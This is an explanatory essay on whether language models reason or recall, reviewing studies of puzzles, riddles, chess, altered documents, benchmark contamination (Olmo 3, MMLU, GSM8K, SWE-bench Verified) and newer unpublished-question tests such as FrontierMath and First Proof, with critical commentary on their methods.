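In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles to test this in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They had reason to distrust public mathematics tests. People had done better on the 2025 edition of the AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, but models had done worse, which might mean that the older questions were in their training data. The puzzles' difficulty was also easy to control. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a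 larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length.

The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. A later re-examination, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), found that in the Tower of Hanoi models began to break the rules or repeat earlier positions beyond about eight discs. Near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also wrote less intermediate text, although they had plenty of their text allowance left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help much.

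Critics replied that the puzzles tested whether models could write out very long lists. A solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, and the study's limit of 64,000 tokens allowed fewer than two tokens per move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models instead had to write a short program that prints the solution. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Critics also noticed that the original river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three were impossible to solve.

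The token limit cannot explain failures at around eight discs, where the solution has only 255 moves. But the length of a solution can cause failures well below any limit. Suppose a model knows the method and gets 999 moves out of 1,000 right. Its chance of a flawless solution is 0.999²⁵⁵, or about 77%, with eight discs, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. A small, constant error rate therefore looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model follows the same procedure throughout. Such errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles grew, and that finding is harder for the critics to dismiss.

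The programming test, which the *Comment* treats as evidence of intact reasoning, is not decisive either. A short program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise, and a model could easily have recalled one. Both sides claimed more than their experiments could show. The Apple study established that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not carry out long procedures reliably, but not that they had memorised the short ones. Newer models can at least produce much longer correct sequences. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps, more than the 1,023 needed for ten discs, although for a different and rather repetitive task.

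### Knights and Knaves

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) controlled what their models had seen by training them on Knights and Knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which.

Suppose Ava says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says, "Ava and I are both knights." If Ben were a knight, Ava would be one too, and her claim that he is a knave would be true, which is a contradiction. So Ben is a knave, and Ava, who said so, is a knight. Adding one word to Ben's statement reverses the answer. Suppose he says, "Ava and I are not both knights." If he were a knave, this would be a lie and both of them would be knights, which is impossible. So Ben is a knight, and Ava, who called him a knave, is a knave. Someone who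 repeated a memorised answer to the first puzzle would get both roles wrong.

In symbols, let Bᵢ be true if person i is a knight, and let Sᵢ be that person's statement. A solution makes the following formula true, where ⇔ means that both sides are true or both are false:

(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (B_N ⇔ S_N)

A program can check this formula, so it can generate new puzzles, alter them slightly and compute the new answers. There are about 10²⁴ different puzzles with eight people, far too many for any model to store. Some alterations changed a statement, or part of one, so that the solution changed. Others changed only the language, for instance by using unusual names or reordering the statements.

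Xie and colleagues' memorisation score combines two quantities. Acc is the share of puzzles that the model solves, and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after an alteration. The score is

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR) = (number solved − number solved both before and after) / total number

If a model solves 90 puzzles out of 100, and still solves 54 of those 90 after a small change, CR is 0.6 and the score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If it still solves 85 of them, the score is 0.05. A model that solves only two puzzles and fails both after the change also has a low score, 0.02, so a low score is a good sign only when accuracy is high.

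A high score needn't mean memorisation, because an unreliable reasoner would also solve some puzzles and then fail their altered versions. A model that has memorised nothing and solves any puzzle, altered or not, half the time would solve 50 out of 100 puzzles. It would then solve 25 of those again after one alteration, which gives a score of 0.25. If such a model's chance of solving a puzzle is g, its expected score is g(1 − g), which is never higher than 0.25, so a score well above that needs another explanation.

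Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini were fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) on 1,000 puzzles of each size from three to eight people. GPT-4o-mini came close to solving every training puzzle of the easier sizes. On the eight-person training puzzles, the models' memorisation scores reached about 0.5, twice the most that unreliability alone could produce. When a prompt reversed the usual definitions, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models got almost everything wrong.

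But the same training made the models better at new puzzles, including ones with more or fewer people than in training. GPT-4o-mini could at first solve almost no eight-person puzzles. After training on 10,000 of them with only their answers, it solved 52% of new ones, whose answers it could not have memorised. Llama 3 8B, unlike GPT-4o-mini, improved even when every answer in its training set was wrong, perhaps because each wrong answer still tended to give some people their correct roles.

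As Llama's training went on, its memorisation score rose while the share of solved puzzles that it lost after an alteration fell. Both can happen because the score counts the lost puzzles as a share of all puzzles, not just those the model solved. For example, a model might solve 30 puzzles out of 100 early in training and lose 24 of them when they change. Later it might solve all 100 and lose 50. Its score would rise from 0.24 to 0.50, so it would have memorised more, but the number of puzzles it could solve in both versions would also rise, from 6 to 50. Memorisation and generalisation grew together, so testing only one would have given a misleading picture of what the model had learned.

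### Riddles without the trick

Fine-tuning shows what can happen under controlled conditions, but not what commercial models have already memorised. To study this, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet, including the one about the fishing trip, and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. Another riddle offers a choice of three doors, which lead to a fire, an assassin, and a lion that has not eaten for three years. The lion is the safe choice, because it must be dead. In the altered version, the first door leads to an empty room and the lion has gone only three days without food, so the right answer is the empty room.

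Nine models each answered every question ten times. On average, they got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% on the genuine riddles to 30.1% on the altered ones, and GPT-5.4 from 91.1% to 43.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, dropping only from 97.8% to 91.1%.

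Difficulty is a poor explanation for the models' wrong answers to the altered riddles, which use ordinary words, are about as long as the originals, and were easier for people. The wrong answers also suggest pattern matching, since 90.8% of them relied on a trick that was no longer in the riddle.

Fascendini and colleagues then tested recall directly by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle to continue. The better a model could complete a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6, which came closest to the original texts overall, also had the largest drop in accuracy when riddles were altered. This resembles an older finding that larger models failed more often when testers swapped the names of programming functions. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro matched Claude in completing 43% of the riddles almost word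 for word and still detected most of the changes, so a model can memorise a riddle without misapplying it.

The models in this study had no extended thinking, and the prompt told them to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, whereas the people could take as long as they liked. The results are therefore about models' quick answers, and the same models might do much better with time to check. Assuming a trick is also a sensible guess, because nearly every text that ends with "How is this possible?" has one. Fascendini and colleagues accept this but reply that the models still did not use the content of the question to decide whether the guess was right. That seems correct, and it matters in practice because people often ask questions that resemble a well-known problem but differ in one important detail.

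### Chess positions from familiar to random

Familiarity comes in degrees, which comparing a riddle with its altered version doesn't capture. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built a rough scale of familiarity from 1,500 chess positions. The first 500 had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of expert games, so there is probably a lot of text about them. The next 500 came from playing ten random legal moves for each side, and none was in the database. For the last 500, a program placed pieces on the board at random, producing legal positions that would almost never come up in a game. The model received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move.

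The clearest result was how often the models suggested illegal chess moves. The figures below are for the models' lowest reasoning setting.

| Model | Well-known positions | After random moves | Random pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that the models had not learned the rules in a general form, because the rules are the same in every position. They are more cautious about the quality of the moves, since strange positions may be harder to play well. Legality may also be harder to check in these positions. Most moves that look natural in a normal opening are legal, but in a scattered position a king may be in check or a piece may have unusual lines open to it. Claude's figures also need some care, because the study counted badly written answers as illegal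 moves, and these made up 14.4% of all Claude's answers and nearly half of its illegal moves. However, fewer than 1% of Gemini's answers were badly written, and its illegal moves rose just as steeply.

GPT-5 played better in every type of position when it was allowed to reason for longer. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much worse each move was than the best available one in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. With moderate instead of minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average loss per move fell from about 51 to 12 in well-known positions, a 77% reduction, and from about 846 to 299 in random ones, a 65% reduction. From this and similar comparisons, they suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. But in absolute terms the improvement was far larger in the random positions, where the model had the least to recall. The evidence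 doesn't favour their explanation over the simpler one that working through a position helps in both cases and strange positions remain difficult.

### Answering from memory when the text says otherwise

People often give a model a document and ask questions about it. If the document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model might ignore it and answer from memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this with the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. They produced ten versions of each with invented people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept the versions coherent, so that events stayed in the same order and the parts of a total still added up. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and answers, and 15 people checked them and corrected almost half.

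All nine models did worse on the invented versions, with overall accuracy falling by between 1.3 and 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate of them, went from 95.7% to 92.3%, which means it made 78% more mistakes. The largest drops were on questions that required an inference other than a calculation or a comparison of dates. Most models lost around ten points on these.

The researchers then checked the wrong answers. If memory had overridden the text, a model should have given the real-world fact instead of the invented one. This happened in only 1.0% to 3.2% of the failed reasoning questions, depending on the model. A tester who saw only the falling scores might have blamed recall for most of the errors. More reasoning did not remove the effect of familiarity. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had a gap of 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 points at its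 highest.

In the models that Tighidet and colleagues tested on mixtures of real and invented details, accuracy fell as they replaced up to about half of the real details, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. When a text gives a real person a false date of birth, a model can confuse it with what it learned about that person in training. This is less likely when everything in the text is invented.

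The study also included questions that needed no reasoning because the document stated the answer. GPT-OSS-20B and its larger version, GPT-OSS-120B, lost between 7 and 8 points on both these and the reasoning questions, so much of their drop may come from reading unfamiliar names and numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.1 points on the stated answers but 7.8 on the reasoning questions, so familiar content seems to have helped it with the reasoning itself.

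## How test questions reach the training data

Altering a familiar problem tests for recall only if the original was in the model's training data, and testers usually have to assume that it was. Other researchers have searched the training data for the test questions, or looked for signs in a model's behaviour that it was trained on them.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) explain in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* that test questions can get into training data when developers collect text from the web, where many benchmarks are public. Blogs and teaching materials also repeat the questions. People who assemble fine-tuning data sometimes include benchmark questions, by accident or to raise a score.

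### Copies, duplicates and practice

In the plainest case, the training data contains an exact copy of a test question. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. The developers of Olmo 3, a language model with published training data, reported its score on this benchmark. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of the puzzles word for word in the model's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's score had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, probably because of the copies. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

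A semantic duplicate of a test question is worded differently, but a model that learns to solve it can also solve the test question. Contamination by semantic duplicates is called soft contamination. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short beginners' exercises in Python, asks for a function that turns a list containing other lists into one flat list. The benchmark's own solution keeps track of the lists it still has to unpack. Olmo 3's training data includes a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs have little code in common, but a model that has learned either one can pass the test.

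A model can also practise on the same kind of task without seeing any test question or its equivalent. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a mathematician who prepares for the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving all its past problems. Besides mathematics, the mathematician learns that in Olympiad problems every assumption is needed and the statement to be proved is always true. This helps with the next Olympiad but much less with mathematics in general. Few people would call such preparation cheating, but it makes an Olympiad score a less reliable measure of general mathematical ability.

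### Searching for shared wording

Developers usually check for contamination with a program that looks for any run of, say, 13 words that appears in both a test question and the training data. This requires access to the training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models. The check also misses paraphrased or translated questions, and it would probably miss the list function described above. Near-copies matter because models may not need a complete copy to remember something. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes research on "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces together what it remembers from several partly overlapping texts.

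Outsiders can search the web for test questions instead. Reddy M and Karmakar did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. They flagged a question if the top five search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. Both conditions held for 13.8% of the questions.

This one small study shows which test questions are online, but not whether any model trained on them. It covered only nine questions per subject, so the 66.7% figure for philosophy means six questions out of nine. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination added about four points to MMLU scores. They did not measure this effect, but calculated it by multiplying the models' accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

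### Asking the model to fill a gap

A tester who can only send questions to a model can hide part of a benchmark question and ask the model to restore it. Reddy M and Karmakar removed one wrong option from each MMLU question, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the exact wording of the missing one. A model can use its knowledge of a subject to work out a right answer, but it would rarely guess the exact wording of a wrong one. The six models they tested reproduced the missing option exactly 14.2% of the time on average. Some of these matches may have been guesses, since anyone who sees the options 10, 20 and 40 might suggest 30 for the fourth.

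A second test removed one long word from each question, and the models restored it 47.4% of the time. The baseline for comparison was 0.002%, the rate for picking words at random, which is much too low because any fluent reader can fill many such gaps from the context. The finding that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation depends heavily on this test, so it should not be read as a contamination rate.

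DeepSeek-R1 never restored a word or an option exactly, yet it produced at least half the words of the missing option 76.6% of the time, more than any other model. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a diffuse form of memory, but a scoring problem seems at least as likely. If the scored answer included R1's long intermediate text, it would contain many of the right words but never match exactly.

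Even when it works well, this method will miss most soft contamination, because a model can learn from a reworded question without learning the original wording.

### Comparing confidence with and without examples

Zawalski and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, developed a check that does not require the model to write anything. Their method is called CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. It measures how probable a model finds a test item on its own, and how probable it finds the same item after another example from the same benchmark. If the benchmark is new to the model, the example shows what kind of text to expect, and the item usually becomes more probable. If the model trained on the benchmark, the example teaches it little and may disrupt its memory of the item. The change for an item x is

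Δ(x) = L(x | c) − L(x)

where c is the added example and L is the average log-probability of the tokens in x. The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative. If the added example makes 80 items out of 100 more probable and 20 less probable, the score is 20%.

Zawalski and colleagues tried this on 13 models with known training data. They compared scores for datasets that the models had and had not trained on. In a randomly chosen pair with one of each, the training dataset had the higher score 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older measures.

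CoDeC needs the probability that the model assigns to each token of a supplied text. Anyone who runs an open model can obtain these probabilities, but a chat window does not show them. The method rates whole datasets, not single questions, and it cannot tell exposure to a benchmark from practice on very similar material. A model fine-tuned on some MMLU questions also looked contaminated on MMLU questions it had never seen, so a high score does not prove that the benchmark was in the training data. Some very varied datasets score as high as 60% even when they are new to the model. The researchers therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and treating any score above 80% as a warning.

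A low score does not prove that a model did not train on a benchmark, either. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (October 2026), Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues applied CoDeC to GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B scored 28.2%, compared with 1.3% for an older model whose training data predates the benchmark. They then made a version that kept the word problems but redefined addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in the prompt. All five models they checked scored 0% on this version, although the models' exposure to the original problems had not changed. Zawalski and colleagues had already found that added labels and other formatting changes lower the score even for data a model trained on. The added definitions probably had the same effect.

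### Searching Olmo 3's data for semantic duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates by comparing meaning instead of wording. They used an embedding model, a program that converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They converted all the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3 and a random 1% of the much larger body of text from the first stage of its training, about 260 gigabytes altogether. For each test question, they took the 100 closest matches in each of five datasets and used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each was a semantic duplicate. A match counted if it contained the same task, a more general one, or the insight needed to solve the test question.

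They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP question and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming tasks. The MBPP result is unsurprising because these are standard exercises that any large collection of code will contain. For about 90% of the MBPP questions, the closest match was a duplicate.

The CodeForces figure is less secure, because the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of problems and the rest of the figure comes from lower-ranked matches. Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, since they searched only part of the data and Gemini missed some duplicates. But checking 100 matches also gives Gemini 100 chances to accept a non-duplicate, and in a check against human labels it accepted up to 5.5% of them. Even if the rate were 1% and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such error among 100 matches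 would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To reduce these errors, the researchers had a stronger model recheck the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted. They also found duplicates more often for easier problems, which makes sense if most of the duplicates are real.

The researchers then ran the filters that developers use against contamination on the duplicates they had found.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
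|---|---|---|
| Matching runs of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Matching runs of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the filters they tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The best single filter removed only 6.5% of these duplicates. But they came from data that the Olmo team had already filtered, so the same filters might remove a larger share from raw data.

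### What training on duplicates does to scores

Finding duplicates does not show that they raised a score. To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The training items came with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers used ZebraLogic, MBPP, and murder mysteries from a benchmark called MuSR. Each mystery is a long story built around a set of clues, so they could make a duplicate by writing a new story around the same or nearly the same clues.

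| Benchmark | Trained on | Score before | After, duplicated half | After, other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
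| MBPP | Exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

(Where the researchers tried several kinds of semantic duplicate, the table gives the kind that most improved the duplicated half.)

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on mysteries without duplicates as on those with them. Recall of particular answers cannot explain this, so the model must have learned something about MuSR mysteries in general. For the mysteries without duplicates, soft contamination was therefore practice on the same kind of task. Fine-tuning on the texts in Olmo 3's data that most resembled MuSR questions made almost no difference. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that similarity of topic is not enough to improve performance, although nothing in that data was very close to a MuSR mystery.

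They also conclude that the improvements mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, which would make this shallow generalisation. But they acknowledge that their comparisons were weak. For MuSR they used TrueDetective, a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28% and random guessing would score about 24%. A model could get better at mysteries and still fail nearly all of these. For ZebraLogic they used science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles, and semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic had produced hardly any improvement that could carry over. MBPP and HumanEval were the closest match, since both ask for short programs, and the score on the related benchmark rose by nearly 12 points. The evidence that soft contamination leads to shallow generalisation therefore comes mainly from MuSR, and the best of the three comparisons is evidence against it.

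In these experiments, the model trained on far more duplicates than it would normally see. To estimate a realistic amount, the researchers took the 0.1% of Olmo 3's data closest to each MBPP question and found that about 40% of these items were duplicates. That is about 4 duplicates of each question per 10,000 training items (0.4 × 0.001). They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and again with 500 of these replaced by MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, training with the duplicates gave higher scores on the other 125 mysteries than training on ordinary examples alone, by 11.4 percentage points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

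This rate is natural for MBPP but probably not for MuSR. Beginners' programming exercises are common online, whereas the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. And because all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, one training example in 20 was a MuSR mystery. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the score of the model without duplicates fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. The experiment shows that a modest number of duplicates can raise scores on unseen questions, but not how inflated any published MuSR score is.

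Spiesberger and colleagues also claim that "true hold-out has never been tried", meaning that nobody has tested a language model with training and test data strictly separated and verified the separation in open training data. This is plausible for large models if semantic duplicates count as leaks. To verify the separation, someone would have to search trillions of tokens by meaning, and these researchers had the resources to search only 1% of the text from the first stage of Olmo 3's training. People would also have to agree on how similar two problems must be to count as duplicates. The researchers think that some of the progress on benchmarks is shallower than it looks, but they do not think the progress is an illusion.

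### New questions in an old style

A tester can also look for recall by writing new questions that closely match an old benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People working for Scale AI wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without using any language model. When other people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were not harder.

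Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Even the models that did worse had not simply memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leaked questions explained only part of the difference. If they had explained all of it, the models with the largest drops should also have assigned the highest probability to the text of GSM8K, but the correlation between the two was only 0.36. One model with a large drop assigned that text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose training data is known to have included a few GSM8K problems, had almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or chose which version of a model to release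 by its score on the benchmark.

Comparing scores on old and new questions reveals such practice only if it helps less with the new ones. A model trained on so many GSM8K-style problems that it can solve nearly any of them will do equally well on GSM1k. The results for the leading models in 2024 are therefore good evidence against recall of particular questions, but they don't rule out shallow generalisation. Ruling that out would require a different benchmark that tests the same skill.

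### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from the history of open-source Python projects, and companies routinely reported scores on it when they released new models. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons why the company stopped reporting these scores. Some tests reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low, and models' training data included some of the problems, which inflates scores.

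OpenAI found the faulty tests by having software engineers review 138 problems, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, 82 (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it uses any other name. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so a model that had never seen the solutions would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

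OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns to find out what they had seen in training. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, from only the problem's ID. The published example for Claude is weaker evidence because Claude quoted lines that the fix had deleted. Those lines had been in the project's public code, and a model can see them while taking the test. The audit does not estimate how many points this exposure added to any model's score.

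GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. If a test requires something that nobody could work out from the question, passing it is good evidence of recall.

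OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. The success rate of leading models on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

### Measuring the effect of exposure

When a model has seen a test question, its developers seldom know how well it would have done without seeing it. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure directly, using 2,048 small programming tasks whose answers nobody could work out. Each task had four options, and a private list determined which was correct, so a model that had not seen the list could only guess.

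Singh trained two versions of each model, one with the answers to half of the tasks in its training data and the other with the answers to the remaining half. The effect of exposure was the average difference in accuracy between the version trained with a task's answer and the version trained without it. Each comparison is between two results on the same task, so it doesn't matter whether some tasks are easier than others.

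Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points after Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points after more thorough changes to their structure. A model can therefore keep its score on reworded questions while relying on recall.

The largest gain was for Gemma 4 31B on database tasks, where accuracy rose from 25.0% to 35.7%. If the model recalled a share m of the answers and guessed the rest with 25% accuracy, then m + (1 − m) × 0.25 = 0.357, which makes m about 14%, even though its training had included each of the answers 64 times. The presence of a question in the training data, even many times over, is therefore weak evidence of how much it raised the score.

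These figures can't be used to correct the scores on a real benchmark. The size of the effect varied a good deal between models and types of task. Some of that variation may come from differences in the settings Singh used when the models answered, such as how much randomness to allow. More importantly, the models could not work out the answers by reasoning. On an ordinary benchmark, exposure adds nothing when a model would have solved the question anyway, but it may let the model answer correctly when it lacks just one step.

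## Building harder tests from questions no model has seen

It is hard to tell whether a model has seen a test question, and even harder to measure how much that raised its score. Testers can avoid both problems by using questions whose answers nobody has published. They have often made these questions very hard too, because leading models already do well on easier ones. However, a hard new question does not necessarily test reasoning.

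### Difficult, unpublished, or unlike anything published

A question is difficult if experts need a lot of time or skill to answer it. It is unpublished if neither the question nor its answer appears in any text a model could have trained on or can look up. It is unlike anything published if no such text contains a method that would solve it with modest changes. A question that is unlike anything published is also unpublished, but difficulty is independent of both.

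The difficulty of a question does not directly affect whether a model can recall the answer. For almost 50 years, mathematicians tried to work out how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, if its ends are to meet in a Möbius band (a loop with a half twist). In 2025, Richard Schwartz published a proof that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. A model trained on his proof could reproduce it without solving anything, and the decades people spent looking for the proof do not make it harder to store. By contrast, the sum of two random ten-digit numbers is easy to work out, but a model almost certainly cannot recall it. Difficult questions are still useful in a test because they leave room for scores to rise.

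If a question is unpublished, a model cannot have memorised its answer, but it may still find the answer by approximate retrieval. Only a question unlike anything published would rule that out, and nobody can be sure that a question meets that standard. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt: "Nothing in math is totally without precedent."

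### What different tests rule out

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of several hundred problems that take specialists hours or days. Each answer is a whole number or a formula, so a program can grade it. All but 12 of the problems are private, which keeps models from finding the answers online, but developers can still train models on similar problems. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026) points out that such answers are well suited to reinforcement learning. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some of the problems and solutions, so outsiders have to trust that the company kept them out of training. A correct final answer also doesn't show that the model could prove it.

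Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025, covers many academic subjects. Its organisers published most of the questions and kept the others private, so that a model that had only learned the public answers would do worse on the private ones. They accepted a question only if leading models had failed it, which makes the test hard but also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models can solve 80% of the other 95. Then 19 sound questions survive the filter along with all 5 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

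The ARC-AGI puzzles differ in that people can solve them without special training, so a model's failure is hard to blame on a lack of expert knowledge. Each puzzle also has its own rule, so knowing the answer to one doesn't help with another. But a developer can generate any number of similar puzzles for training. Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of the ARC colour code showed that a model can be familiar with the format even when the particular puzzle is new.

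Testers can also use questions based on material published after a model's training data ends. RealMath collects theorems from newly posted research papers and turns them into questions with short answers. Its questions are public, and the organisers intend to replace them regularly. If the model cannot search the web, and its developer has correctly stated the end date for every stage of training, the model cannot be recalling the paper itself. It may still have seen an earlier talk, draft or closely related theorem. The protection is also temporary, because the next model may train on this year's papers.

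### How quickly models caught up

Two of these tests went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 14 months or less. The FrontierMath results below come from a September 2026 report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and the ARC-AGI-3 results come from ARC Prize.

| Test | Date | Questions or set-up | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Original 50 problems | About 5% |
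| FrontierMath Tier 4 | September 2026 | Corrected set of 43 problems | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | At release | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Private games | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | Model keeps only its written notes | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | Software also keeps its hidden working state | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

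The two FrontierMath scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI replaced the question set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The grading program may therefore have rejected some correct early answers. But if the share of errors was similar in Tier 4, more than half of its problems were sound, and models that scored 5% must have failed nearly all of those too. The ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by 37 points for the same model on the same day, so that test partly measures the software around the model.

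These gains could come from better reasoning or from training aimed at the format, for example on thousands of problems with short answers or hundreds of small games. As with Olmo 3 and the murder mysteries, such training could raise scores even on questions the model has never seen, so keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this. A different kind of test of the same ability would be more informative, such as asking for proofs instead of final answers in mathematics.

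### First Proof's first ten questions

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten questions from their own research in a project called First Proof. They had already answered every question but had not put the answers online or mentioned them in talks. Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger one, and each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The group posted the answers in encrypted form, which fixed them in advance without revealing them, and released them on 13 February.

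Models could search the web, as a working mathematician would. Abouzaid and colleagues argued that leading models had become so good at searching the literature and translating questions from one form to another that these skills were hard to distinguish from problem-solving. They tried about 20 candidate questions on commercial models and kept only those for which no model found an existing answer. They also turned off data sharing, though Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30.

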